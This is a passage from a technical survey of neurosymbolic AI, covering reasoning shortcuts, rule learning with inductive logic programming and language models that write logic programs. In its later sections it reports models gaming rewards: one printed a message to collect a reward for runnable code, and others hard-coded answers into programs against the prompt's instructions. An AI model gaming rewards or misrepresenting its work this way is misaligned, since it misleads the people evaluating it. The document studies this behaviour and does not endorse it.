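The direct remedy is to label the concepts, for example by marking which training images contain a pedestrian. Such labels cost money, and in the worst case they have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misidentify concepts in the rest. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. The network needs far fewer labels if it identifies each concept separately, because what it learns about a concept then carries over to new combinations.

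Choosing well which images to label also helps. Takemura and colleagues give an example with the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if each digit must have a different reading, eight sets of readings fit both sums. Labeling an image of 0 eliminates six of them, and labeling an image of 1 eliminates one more, so two labels are enough.

Sometimes an extra rule can replace labels. If the car's program also has a rule that red and green lights are never on together, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will violate it whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. But adding a rule to arithmetic would change what addition means.

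Another option is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts. Marconato and colleagues take the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and add a second label for whether the first digit is larger. This excludes some shortcuts, but reading the digits 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1 still gives the right sums and comparisons. If the labels are sums and products instead, a network can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they claim that sums and products together leave only the intended reading of these two pairs. Using all three labels does exclude every shortcut. The mistake suggests checking a proposed set of tasks with a solver instead of trusting intuition.

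### Prototypes and reconstruction

Prototypes make a few labels go a long way. The network turns each image into a list of numbers z, its embedding, and the prototype m_c of a concept c is the average embedding of a few labelled examples. The closer an image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

If two concepts are at squared distances 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. During training, the rules still push the embeddings towards correct answers, but similarity to the labelled examples now also affects every step.

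In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) added prototypes to DeepProbLog and gave it one labelled example per concept. On MNIST-EvenOdd, its average concept F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, rose from 4% to 96%. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%.

The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept cluster together. That is plausible for handwritten digits and simple shapes, but less so for pedestrians, who may be far away, half hidden or on bicycles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on the real driving images of BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as not preventing every shortcut on that dataset.

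Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network has to redraw the image from the concepts, and the loss penalises differences from the original. In MNIST-Half, this works against both shortcuts. The one with a = 3 maps both 2 and 4 to 3, so the concept doesn't determine which digit the second network should draw. The one with a = 4 maps both 1 and 3 to 1, which causes the same problem. But reconstruction can't detect a clean swap. If every pedestrian is labelled "red light" and every red light "pedestrian", no information is lost, and the second network learns to draw a pedestrian for "red light". Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe reconstruction as effective only in limited settings and note that it fails on harder rsbench tasks.

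### Does the choice of system matter?

All systems that apply the rules correctly to definite concepts share the shortcuts that the formula counts, but training could still tend to lead them to different interpretations of the symbols. Takemura and Inoue tested this on MNIST-Half with their matrix encoding of logic programs, adding more sums step by step. The table gives the percentage of test digits from 0 to 4 that each system recognised, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP appears twice, once with the permitted digit pairs written out and once with a general rule for addition.

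| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP, pairs | NeurASP, general rule | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| plus 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| plus all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

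The 41% in the first row is the accuracy expected from a shortcut. Both wrong readings get only the 0s and 1s right, and those digits make up 41% of the standard test images of 0 to 4. An average this close to 41% means practically every run ended in a wrong reading.

The sum 0 + 2 = 2 forces φ(2) = 2, so only the intended reading fits from the second row on. Errors in those rows come from training that has not found the solution, and counting shortcuts cannot predict them. The matrix method improved gradually, while NeurASP with written-out pairs did better in three of the four lower rows.

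The last two systems apparently failed to learn the sums at all. Takemura and Inoue attribute their low scores to difficulty escaping shortcuts, but any reading that fits the four sums gets at least the 0s and 1s right and would score about 41%. Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1%, which matches the share of 0s in the test set, as if the network had labelled every image a 0. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, which is worse than guessing.

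Another problem with the comparison is that the rules printed for the matrix method specify the intended digits for each sum, for example 2 and 3 for the sum 5, which is close to labelling the digits. Taken literally, such rules exclude both shortcuts, which makes the method's 41% in the first row hard to explain. The experiments give good reason to add informative training examples, but little reason to choose a system for its resistance to shortcuts.

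### Keeping several meanings open

When two meanings fit the data equally well, a network's output should ideally include both. One way to do this is to train several networks until each predicts the labels correctly, then compare their concepts. On MNIST-Half, if three networks each learned a different one of the three readings, they would all give the same answers for 0 and 1. For an image of a 2, one would output 2, another 3 and the third 4. Averaging their outputs gives each of these digits a probability of one third, so the user can see which digits are in doubt.

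BEARS, a method published by Emanuele Marconato and co-workers in 2024, builds on such an ensemble. In the ambulance example, half of the networks might classify a pedestrian as "pedestrian" and half as "red light". The average probability of a pedestrian is then 0.5, high enough for a program with a cautious threshold to stop. Training several networks takes more computation, however, and they may all learn the same shortcut. In that case they agree, and the average does not reveal the uncertainty.

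A single network usually can't express this kind of doubt, because most neurosymbolic systems treat the concepts as independent given the image. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the network gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Its output should mean that one or the other is present. But under independence, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule gives "stop" a probability of only 0.75, and the loss is −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if at least one concept has probability 1.

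Training therefore rewards the network for becoming certain, even though the data favour neither meaning. Similarly, in digit addition, each gradient step strengthened whichever proof was already stronger. In 2025, Emile van Krieken and co-workers showed that the independence assumption prevents models from correctly representing uncertainty over combinations of concepts. An ensemble avoids the problem because each of its networks can be certain of a different meaning. In the example, every network stops with probability 1, and uncertainty about the reason appears only in the average over networks. NeSyDM, a 2026 system, addresses the same problem with a diffusion model, which can represent dependent concepts.

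Reporting uncertainty about what a symbol means shows where a label would be most useful, though it does not correct a wrong meaning. Takemura and colleagues suggest asking first about the concept on which the remaining readings disagree most. Given a complete list of k + 1 readings that fit, at most k such questions are needed to identify the right one.

### Large pretrained models

A large model trained on images and text from the internet may not avoid the problem, even though it has in effect had concept labels by seeing the word "pedestrian" next to many pictures of pedestrians. Some researchers use such models to label concepts automatically, but Marconato and colleagues warn that this can add a lot of noise to the training data, and cite work from 2025 in which these models got even basic concepts wrong.

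Occasional wrong labels are a different fault from a systematic swap, and a company can estimate their frequency by checking a sample. But starting from a good pretrained network does not remove a shortcut from the task. If the company then trains the network on driving actions alone, the intended and swapped meanings still give the same loss. The network will probably stay near the meaning it started with, though the training objective does not require it to. Marconato and colleagues discuss large pretrained models among the field's extensions and open problems.

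### What a proof about pedestrians covers

Shortcuts also affect formal verification. An engineer may want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. No formula defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so one approach is to use a trained network as the definition. The verifier then proves only that the car stops whenever this network labels something a pedestrian.

For the ambulance with swapped concepts, the statement "in an emergency, the vehicle never drives on when there is a pedestrian" passes this check, because the rules stop the ambulance whenever the network reports a pedestrian. But the network reports a pedestrian when the light is red. A verifier can examine every possible input and find no violation, even though the ambulance would drive on towards a real person.

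The missing step is to test the concept itself on labelled images not used in training. A table comparing true concepts with reported ones reveals a swap, but a single summary number may miss it. For example, rsbench's concept collapse measure detects when a network merges several concepts into one, but gives a perfect score to a network that swaps concepts without merging any. Testing on labelled images gives an error rate for the kinds of images in the sample, so the combined claim about real pedestrians is statistical even when the part about the rules is proved.

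## Learning the rules from examples

In the systems described so far, people wrote most or all of the rules. Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that searches for them. Its goal, as Cropper and Dumančić (2022) define it in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, is to find a set of logical rules that generalises training examples. The learner receives positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and background knowledge B, which is itself a logic program. It looks for a set of rules H such that

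B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "entails".

### Finding "grandparent"

Suppose the background knowledge describes a family of four:

```
parent(ada, ben).   parent(ben, cleo).   parent(ben, dan).
older(ada, ben).    older(ben, cleo).    older(cleo, dan).
older(ada, cleo).   older(ben, dan).     older(ada, dan).
```

The positive examples are that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo and of Dan. The negative examples are that Ada is not a grandparent of Ben, and Ben is not a grandparent of Cleo. This rule fits all four:

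```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

Three wrong rules also fit the examples. They replace `parent` with `older` in one or both conditions. One of them makes X a grandparent of Y whenever X is older than someone who is older than Y, so Ben becomes the grandparent of his own son Dan, because Cleo's age is between theirs. Adding "Ben is not a grandparent of Dan" to the negative examples excludes two of the three. The third, "X is older than a parent of Y", still fits, because Ada is the only person here who is older than Ben. To exclude it, the data would need someone like an older sister of Ben's. The examples are consistent with several meanings, much as they are in a reasoning shortcut, but here a person can read the learned rule and see what is wrong with it.

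### The size of the search

With ten binary predicates and three variables, there are 10 × 3² = 90 possible conditions. That allows 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 rules with two conditions and 117,480 with three, even if the left-hand side is fixed. If a program may have two rules of up to three conditions each, there are about 7.4 billion programs. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give the general formula. With d predicates of at most a arguments, v variables and at most m conditions, the number of possible right-hand sides is at most

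Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ C(d·vᵃ, i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

Every learner therefore needs a language bias, a set of restrictions on the rules it considers. The user may list the permitted predicates, give their arguments types, or supply templates called metarules. With 10 predicates to choose from, the "chain" metarule P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B) leaves only 10 × 10 = 100 rules to try for a given target. These include the right definition of "grandparent", but if `parent` is the only useful predicate, none of them can define "sibling", which needs two children of the same person. Cropper and Morel consider the choice of metarules the major problem with this approach. To supply the right template, the user must already know a good part of the rule to be learned.

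Their own system, Popper, prunes the search by learning from failed attempts. An answer set solver generates a candidate program, Prolog tests it on the examples, and each failure adds constraints on what the solver may generate next. For example, the candidate `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y)` misses both positive examples. Extra conditions can only make a rule apply less often, so every longer version of it will miss them too. This one test eliminates 89 + 3,916 = 4,005 other rules with up to three conditions drawn from the 90. The candidate also entails negative examples, so any program that contains it will fail too.

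The candidate `grandparent(X,Y) :- older(X,Y)` fails differently, because it covers the negative examples as well as both positive ones. Popper then discards programs that contain this rule but keeps versions with extra conditions, since one of those might be right. The search ends when Popper finds a smallest program that fits the examples or, if the space is finite, when it has ruled out every permitted program, which proves that none fits. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) adds a step that finds which part of a program caused it to fail, so that Popper can rule out more programs after each failure.

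Some rules are pointless regardless of the examples. If parents are always older than their children, the condition `older(X,Y)` is redundant in a rule that also requires `parent(X,Y)`. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, use the background knowledge to find such rules and remove them before the search. In their best case, ten seconds of preprocessing cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. However, the method relies on the closed-world assumption. If a company's records contain no suspended visitor, the method will treat the combination as impossible and discard every rule about suspended visitors.

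### Rules with weights

Gradient descent is another way to search for rules. ∂ILP, which Evans and Grefenstette presented in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), generates every rule that fits a template and attaches weights to them. Softmax turns the weights into probabilities, which the system uses to take a weighted average of the rules' conclusions.

Suppose there are only two candidate definitions of "grandparent", "parent of a parent" and plain "parent", with equal weights. The first derives that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo and the second does not, so after one step of inference the statement has the value 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A training step raises the weight of the first definition and lowers the second's. Once the weights are 3 and 0, the value is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. After training, a person reads off the rules whose probability exceeds a threshold,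 which Evans and Grefenstette set at 0.1.

The cost is memory. ∂ILP defines each predicate by exactly two rules and stores a weight for every pair. In one of the paper's examples, the two templates generate 8 and 58 rules, hence 464 pairs. One of the two main users of memory is a set of intermediate results containing

3 · n · |C| · Σ (number of rule pairs for each learned predicate)

numbers, where |C| is the number of objects and n, the number of possible facts, grows with |C|². For the 464 pairs and four objects, this is about 184,000 numbers. For 100 objects it is 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, and for 1,000 objects it is 11 terabytes. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only problems with small training sets. They also limited rules to two conditions and predicates to two arguments.

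Gradient descent can get stuck, too. The ∂ILP team looked for training settings that solved each of ten tasks from at least 5% of random starting points, which is a low threshold. On one task, recognising cycles in a graph, ∂ILP succeeded every time. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) notes that the templates still require careful human engineering and are always somewhat specific to the task. Later systems such as dNL-ILP, described in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), learn rules without restrictive templates.

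### Exceptions and wrong labels

The door program's rule for employees contains "not suspended", which the original Popper could not learn because its rules have no negation. ILASP learns answer set programs, which can express such exceptions. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) explains that ILASP combines brave induction, where an example must hold in at least one answer set, with cautious induction, where it must hold in all of them.

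ILASP3, the version Cropper and Morel examined, lists every permitted rule before it searches, so it handles long rules poorly. FastLAS belongs to the same family. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses its successor, FastLAS2, because answer set programs suit rules that new information can overturn. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies rule learning to legal decisions.

Real examples contain mistakes, and a learner that must fit every example will fail or learn nonsense. ILASP3 gives each example a penalty and looks for the program with the lowest total cost:

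cost(H) = length of H + penalties of the examples that H gets wrong

Suppose Ben, who is suspended, once got in because a colleague held the door, and the penalty for each example the rules fail to explain is 2. A rule that admits any employee who arrives with a colleague has a length of 3, counting its left-hand side and two conditions. This exceeds the penalty of 2, so the learner treats the incident as an error. If the same thing happens twice, the total penalty is 4, and the learner adds the rule. The log records who got in, not who should have, so the learner cannot distinguish a wrong label from a habit of letting in people who should be kept out, whatever the penalty.

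Popper could not handle wrong labels in 2020, but a method added in 2024 handles them by minimising the combined length of the rules and the errors. In ∂ILP, a wrong label only adds to the loss.

### Predicates that nobody supplied

Suppose the facts about a family mention only `father` and `mother`. Defining "grandparent" then takes four rules, one for each combination. With an extra predicate, three are enough:

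```
grandparent(X, Y) :- p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

∂ILP found this program. The predicate `p1` means "parent", but neither the facts nor the examples contain it. Finding such predicates is called predicate invention, and it makes the search much larger, because the learner must define the new predicate while using it. Cropper and Morel's comparison shows where five systems stood in 2020:

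| System | Restrictions the user supplies | Wrong labels | Invents predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | permitted predicates and argument types | yes | no |
| Metagol | metarules | no | yes |
| ILASP3 | permitted predicates and argument types | yes | partly |
| ∂ILP | templates | yes | partly |
| Popper | permitted predicates | no | no |

The user must still specify in advance how many arguments an invented predicate has and their types. A more recent learner, described in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026), invents predicates as it learns, but relies on fixed metarules and a strict type system to keep the search finite.

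A reader also learns very little from an invented predicate called `p1`. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose predicates with meaningful names, such as `same_color`, and run each one in Prolog on some examples. The model is told which examples satisfy the predicate and can revise it. Aleph then learns rules with the enlarged vocabulary. The task was to learn nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the model would not recognise them. On its own, Aleph learned six when each card had a fixed position and none when positions were not fixed. In the harder setting, predicates from seven language models raised the average success rate to 58% without checking, 73% when the model criticised its own work and 80% with the Prolog check. The 80% fell to 67% without a store of predicates from earlier hands.

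Checking with Prolog clearly helps. The comparison with Aleph alone is weaker evidence, because Aleph cannot invent predicates and Yu and colleagues did not run a system that can, such as Metagol.

### Raw input

All these learners need symbols as input. To learn from images of digits, a developer can first train a network to recognise the digits and then learn rules from its output, as Evans and Grefenstette did with ∂ILP. Other systems, such as Meta_Abd, train the network and learn the rules at the same time.

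Learning the rule and the digit readings together makes reasoning shortcuts worse. When the rule for addition is fixed, many wrong readings of the digits give wrong sums. If the learner can also choose the rule, it can pick one that compensates for the wrong readings. For each of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten labels to the ten digits, some table of sums gives the right answer for every pair of images. Restricting the learner to ordinary addition removes this freedom, but then a person has supplied the most important part of the rule.

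### Language models that propose, solvers that test

*ADVENT* uses a language model only for vocabulary. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, let it propose the rules themselves, in place of Popper's answer set solver. The model receives the background knowledge and all the examples and writes three candidate programs. Prolog tests them, and the next prompt reports which examples the best candidate got wrong. On 30 tasks from Popper's own test suite, every system found a program that fits all the examples:

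| System | Average rounds | Average time per task | Rounds with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 s | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 s | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 s | 2.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 s | 1.9 |

The language models needed fewer rounds but much more time. They also needed less guidance, since Popper received limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules. However, they lack Popper's guarantee, so a program may still exist even if a language model finds none.

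Since the tasks are public, the models may have seen solutions to them. To test for this, Benterki and colleagues replaced all predicate names with labels such as p1. The success rate did not change, which they take as evidence that the models infer rules. The test does not establish this, because a model can still recognise a familiar task from the structure of its data. When Yu and colleagues gave the two attributes of a playing card generic names such as X₁, the model immediately recognised poker.

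One of the 30 tasks, a standard analysis of which memory locations a program's pointers can refer to, had no negative examples. Gemini produced the textbook rules. Popper found a program that fits coincidences in the data and would fail on larger inputs. GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule while trying to shorten it, and the result still passed every test. Prolog checks candidates only against the given examples, so it cannot detect mistakes like this.

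(Translating a written policy into rules, rather than examples, is a separate problem for language models.)

### Is it safer than deep learning?

Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, compared the method with deep learning. They call a learning system safe if its goals are specified correctly, it acts robustly according to them, and people have assurance of both. Their comparison covers six properties:

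| Property | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | add the requirement to the background knowledge as a formula | mostly soft penalties in the loss |
| Robustness to changed input | renaming and duplicate examples make no difference; one reversed label can change everything | often tolerates small changes, but not adversarial ones |
| Inductive bias | the user controls rule length, vocabulary and search order | the user chooses the architecture, but why training favours some solutions is poorly understood |
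| Verification | NP-hard, but often easy in practice | NP-hard; in 2020, complete tools handled thousands of nodes |
| Editing | add or remove a rule | hard to change in a controlled way |
| Transparency | people can read the rules | needs separate methods of explanation |

Inductive bias here means the assumptions a learner uses to get from a finite set of examples to a general rule. Leech and colleagues add that customising this bias heavily comes close to writing the solution by hand.

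Each advantage has limits. In a system that tolerates wrong labels, giving a requirement through examples encourages the learned rules to meet it but doesn't guarantee that they will, and a probabilistic system can violate even the background knowledge. Some requirements, especially human values, are hard to write as formulas. The order of the examples can affect which of several fitting programs Metagol finds first. Systems are also less robust to renaming when a language model proposes the rules, as the extra rounds in *ALBI* show.

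To verify a learned program, one adds the negation of the requirement and looks for a contradiction. Take the requirement that a visitor whose host is an employee in good standing may enter, and assume that some such visitor may not. The door program's employee rule admits the host, its visitor rule then admits the visitor, and this contradicts the assumption. The requirement therefore holds for everyone, including people who are not yet in the records. The worst case is NP-hard for networks as well, so the advantage lies in the small size and simple structure of typical learned programs, not in a better guarantee. (What verifiers can prove about networks is a subject of its own.)

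There is little evidence on how transparent learned programs are. In a study of 16 people, participants who saw a learned program could apply a definition they had been unable to work out from examples, but more complex programs were harder to use. A program with thousands of learned rules would presumably be no easier to understand than a neural network.

Leech and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem, that the method lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks. They counted about 130 researchers in the field worldwide and about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory, so more effort might narrow the gap. But the method's advantages exist only where the data are already symbolic, and combining it with neural networks tends to remove them. For example, a readable rule about pedestrians is of limited use if nobody knows what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

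The comparison surveys arguments and earlier results, without new experiments. Three of the six advantages (verification, editing and transparency) come from the form of the finished program, so a program written by hand would have them too. Learning can produce such a program when nobody can write it by hand.

### Learned rules as draft specifications

Leech and colleagues suggest learning rules from examples to specify safe behaviour, a use in which the method does not have to compete with neural networks. People who cannot define safe behaviour can often give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. One learning system would turn the examples into rules, people would check and correct the rules, and another learning system would use the corrected rules as its specification.

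Suppose a learner produced the door program's two rules from a log in which no visitor was ever suspended. The employee rule requires that the person is not suspended, but the visitor rule has no such condition, so a suspended visitor with a host in good standing gets in. A manager who compares the two rules has a fair chance of noticing the missing condition. A neural network trained on the same log might have the same flaw, but it would have no readable rules for the manager to check.

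The drawback is that the reader has to notice a missing condition. Learners select short programs, so they omit conditions that no example requires, and rare dangers are the most likely to be absent from the examples. The damaged pointer rule in *ALBI* was an error of this kind. Leech and colleagues also say that the corrected rules can be transferred intact to the other system. That is true if the system executes the rules, but not if they only shape its training loss.

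In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), Chen and Ma come close to carrying out the proposal. They ran Popper on the reasoning steps of language models to learn how family relations combine, for example that a father's sister is an aunt. Their system then checked new reasoning against the resulting table. When a step contradicted the table, the system corrected the step and had the model continue from there. On problems that take eight to ten steps, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.1% to 61.9% for a small Qwen model.

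Before using the table, however, Chen and Ma checked it against a correct one and filled in whatever was missing. The experiment therefore shows that a good specification helps, but not that Popper can learn one. A correct table already existed for family relations, but there is none in the cases Leech and colleagues have in mind, so people have to do the checking.

A solver could make their task easier by searching for a second program that also fits the examples, and for a case where the two programs give different answers. For "grandparent", that case would be Cleo and her father's elder sister. For the door, it would be a suspended visitor whose host is in good standing. A manager who might have overlooked the missing condition can easily say whether that visitor should get in.

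## Language models that write logic programs

Most companies already have an access policy written in English. Instead of learning rules from a log, a company could have a language model translate the policy into a logic program and let a solver answer questions about who may enter. Researchers call automatic translation from natural language into a formal language autoformalisation. If the solver can't run the program, its error message goes back to the model, which corrects the program and tries again. Once the program runs, the user gets an answer and, with many solvers, a proof.

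The puzzle that Henry Kautz gave GPT-4, in the volume edited by Nerode and Liu, is small enough to follow from text to answer. Three houses stand in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles own one each, and each house has one pet, either a bird, a cat or a dog. The cat lives in Alice's house, the dog does not live next door to the cat, and Charles's house is to the right of Alice's. As an answer set program, this becomes:

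```
house(1..3).   person(alice; bob; charles).   pet(bird; cat; dog).
1 { owns(P,H) : house(H) } 1 :- person(P).
1 { lives(A,H) : house(H) } 1 :- pet(A).
:- owns(P,H), owns(Q,H), P != Q.
:- lives(A,H), lives(B,H), A != B.
:- owns(alice,H), not lives(cat,H).
:- lives(dog,H), lives(cat,G), |H-G| = 1.
:- owns(alice,H), owns(charles,G), G < H.
```

Lines 2 to 5 put each person in a different house and do the same for the pets, and the last three lines are the clues. The cat and the dog must be at opposite ends of the row. Since Charles is to Alice's right, Alice and the cat are in house 1, the bird is in house 2 and the dog is in house 3. The solver returns two answer sets because Charles could own either house 2 or house 3. If "to the right" meant "immediately to the right", he could only own house 2. A puzzle normally has one solution, so getting two is a good reason to reread that clue, but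 the solver can't determine which reading Kautz intended.

### Logic-LM, LINC and s(CASP)

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. In Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and co-workers, a language model translates each problem into a formal language suited to that problem, and a solver for that language runs the result. The model uses the solver's error messages to revise its translation. LINC, by Theo Olausson and co-workers, translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. LINC does this several times and takes the most common result, which can reduce the effect of occasional errors.

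Both systems leave the whole translation to the model. In STAR and AutoConcierge, also from 2023, PADL panellist Gopal Gupta and his group in Dallas used the language model only to turn sentences into facts, and people wrote the rules. If a customer asks a restaurant assistant for a cheap curry, the model writes facts such as `price(cheap)` and `food(curry)`, and the rules determine what to ask next or which restaurant to recommend. The solver, s(CASP), runs answer set programs backwards from the query, much as Prolog does, so it doesn't have to instantiate the whole program first. It also returns a justification that lists the rules and facts behind an answer. Because the model cannot change the rules, a mistranslation can spoil only the conversation in which it occurs.

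Other researchers have tried to make the translation more reliable. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning text into answer set programs, cites two such attempts. CNL2ASP converts sentences written in a controlled form of English, and LLASP is a language model fine-tuned for the task. Controlled English removes much of the guesswork, but someone first has to rewrite the policy in it. Logitext, described in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), formalises only the parts of a document that benefit from logic. A clause such as "visitors must behave reasonably" could stay in English for a language model to judge, while a solver handles the logical connections between clauses.

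### Models trained to call a solver

Language models have probably seen little Prolog in training, and small ones struggle to write it. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) therefore used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve grade-school word problems in Prolog (*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*). The model wrote several programs for each problem, Prolog ran them, and training made high-scoring programs more likely.

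The scoring rule strongly affected the kind of program the model learned to write. When the rule rewarded correct answers and the right format, the best version solved 89.9% of 375 validation problems, with up to 20 attempts at each until a program printed a number. But models trained this way tended to reason in English and use Prolog only for the last calculation. With one of the prompts, 49.6% of the programs both defined their own predicate and contained an arithmetic constraint. A scoring rule that also rewarded structure and penalised hard-coded answers raised this to 94.7%, but accuracy fell somewhat. This trade-off matters for auditing because a program that only states the answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

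Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, reward the translation directly. Their training puzzles come from SAT-Bench, whose makers started with logical formulas and had a language model turn them into stories, so every puzzle has a known correct translation. If F is the correct formula and G is the model's, a solver looks for a solution of

(F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (G ∧ ¬F).

Any solution is a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the model earns a point. A correct answer earns another point, a wrong one costs slightly more than a point, and "I don't know" costs nothing. Since the questions are all yes-or-no, guessing loses points on average. The table shows results for a model with 9 billion parameters:

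| Training | Correct answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No reward for equivalence | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No worked examples beforehand | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Without the reward for equivalence, the model sometimes wrote code that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned the small reward for code that runs. In that setting, at least 10.6% of all attempts gave the correct answer without a correct formula. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how well a model translates, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

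Large reasoning models also take shortcuts. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three such models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. Even so, in 85% of attempts the model tried out or ruled out values in its reasoning text before writing the program, and in 77% it reached a complete answer there. Most programs then computed the answer again, so the extra reasoning was merely wasted. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took something from the earlier answer:

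| What the program takes from the earlier answer | Programs | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: it prints the answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Some decisions, fixed in the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| A search order that leads to the answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Nothing | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

When the earlier answer was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93% of the time, so they cannot be distinguished by their outputs alone. In the last row, 37 of the 84 programs printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning text without copying it. The model probably misread the problem once, then based both the reasoning text and the program on that misreading.

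Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the premature solving without lowering accuracy. The model had to state the rules without knowing the particular case, as a declarative programmer would.

### Current models with and without a solver

By 2024, solvers had lost most of their benefit on easy problems. Mellgren and colleagues cite results by Nasim Borazjanizadeh and Steven Piantadosi, who added Prolog to two OpenAI models. This raised accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 92.0% to 95.2% for the stronger GPT-4.

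Newer comparisons are mixed. On SAT-Bench, Sun and Meel's 9-billion-parameter model scored 97.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (93.0%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (92.0%). On Enigmata, a collection of other kinds of puzzles, it scored 59.9%, compared with 72.5% and 70.9% for the commercial models. Its lead on SAT-Bench is weak evidence for solvers in general, because the model had trained on SAT-Bench puzzles and neither commercial model is its maker's strongest. A fairer comparison is with the same small model trained to use tools but without any incentive to choose a solver, which scored 83.5% on SAT-Bench.

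In the experiments by Amonkar and colleagues, 2% of the complete answers that could be checked in the reasoning text were wrong for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for a Qwen model and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. A solver therefore has little left to correct for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Large problems also remained harder when the models wrote programs. On a meeting-planning task, the programs' accuracy fell from 70% for the smallest third of the problems to 51% for the largest third.

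The best evidence for solvers comes from questions that need several steps. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps. In some of them, a step is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model with the relevant text supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
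| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Model supplies facts, solver applies rules | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Even with three times as much reasoning, the model alone did not exceed 80% on the questions with a missing link. A solver will not fill in a missing step just because the conclusion sounds plausible. But Logic-LM also uses a solver, and it did slightly worse than the model alone. The successful system, like Gupta's, needed only basic facts from the model.

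On ContractNLI, a test about the content of contracts, the two models that Li and colleagues tried scored about 80% without a solver. Both scored 0% with Logic-LM, and they scored 16.0% and 0.2% with LINC. Judging by the zeros, these older pipelines seem to have mostly failed to produce usable output, and a rival team ran them, so the scores probably understate what a careful adaptation could achieve. Even so, adding a solver can make a capable model perform much worse.

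### Errors a solver reports

A solver rejects a program with a missing bracket or a call to a function that does not exist. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, many of the failed programs written by Qwen called functions that the solver Z3 does not have. These errors are easy to repair because the error message shows where the problem is. In one of the set-ups that Mellgren and colleagues tested, syntax errors, variables without values, endless recursion and non-numeric answers all triggered another attempt.

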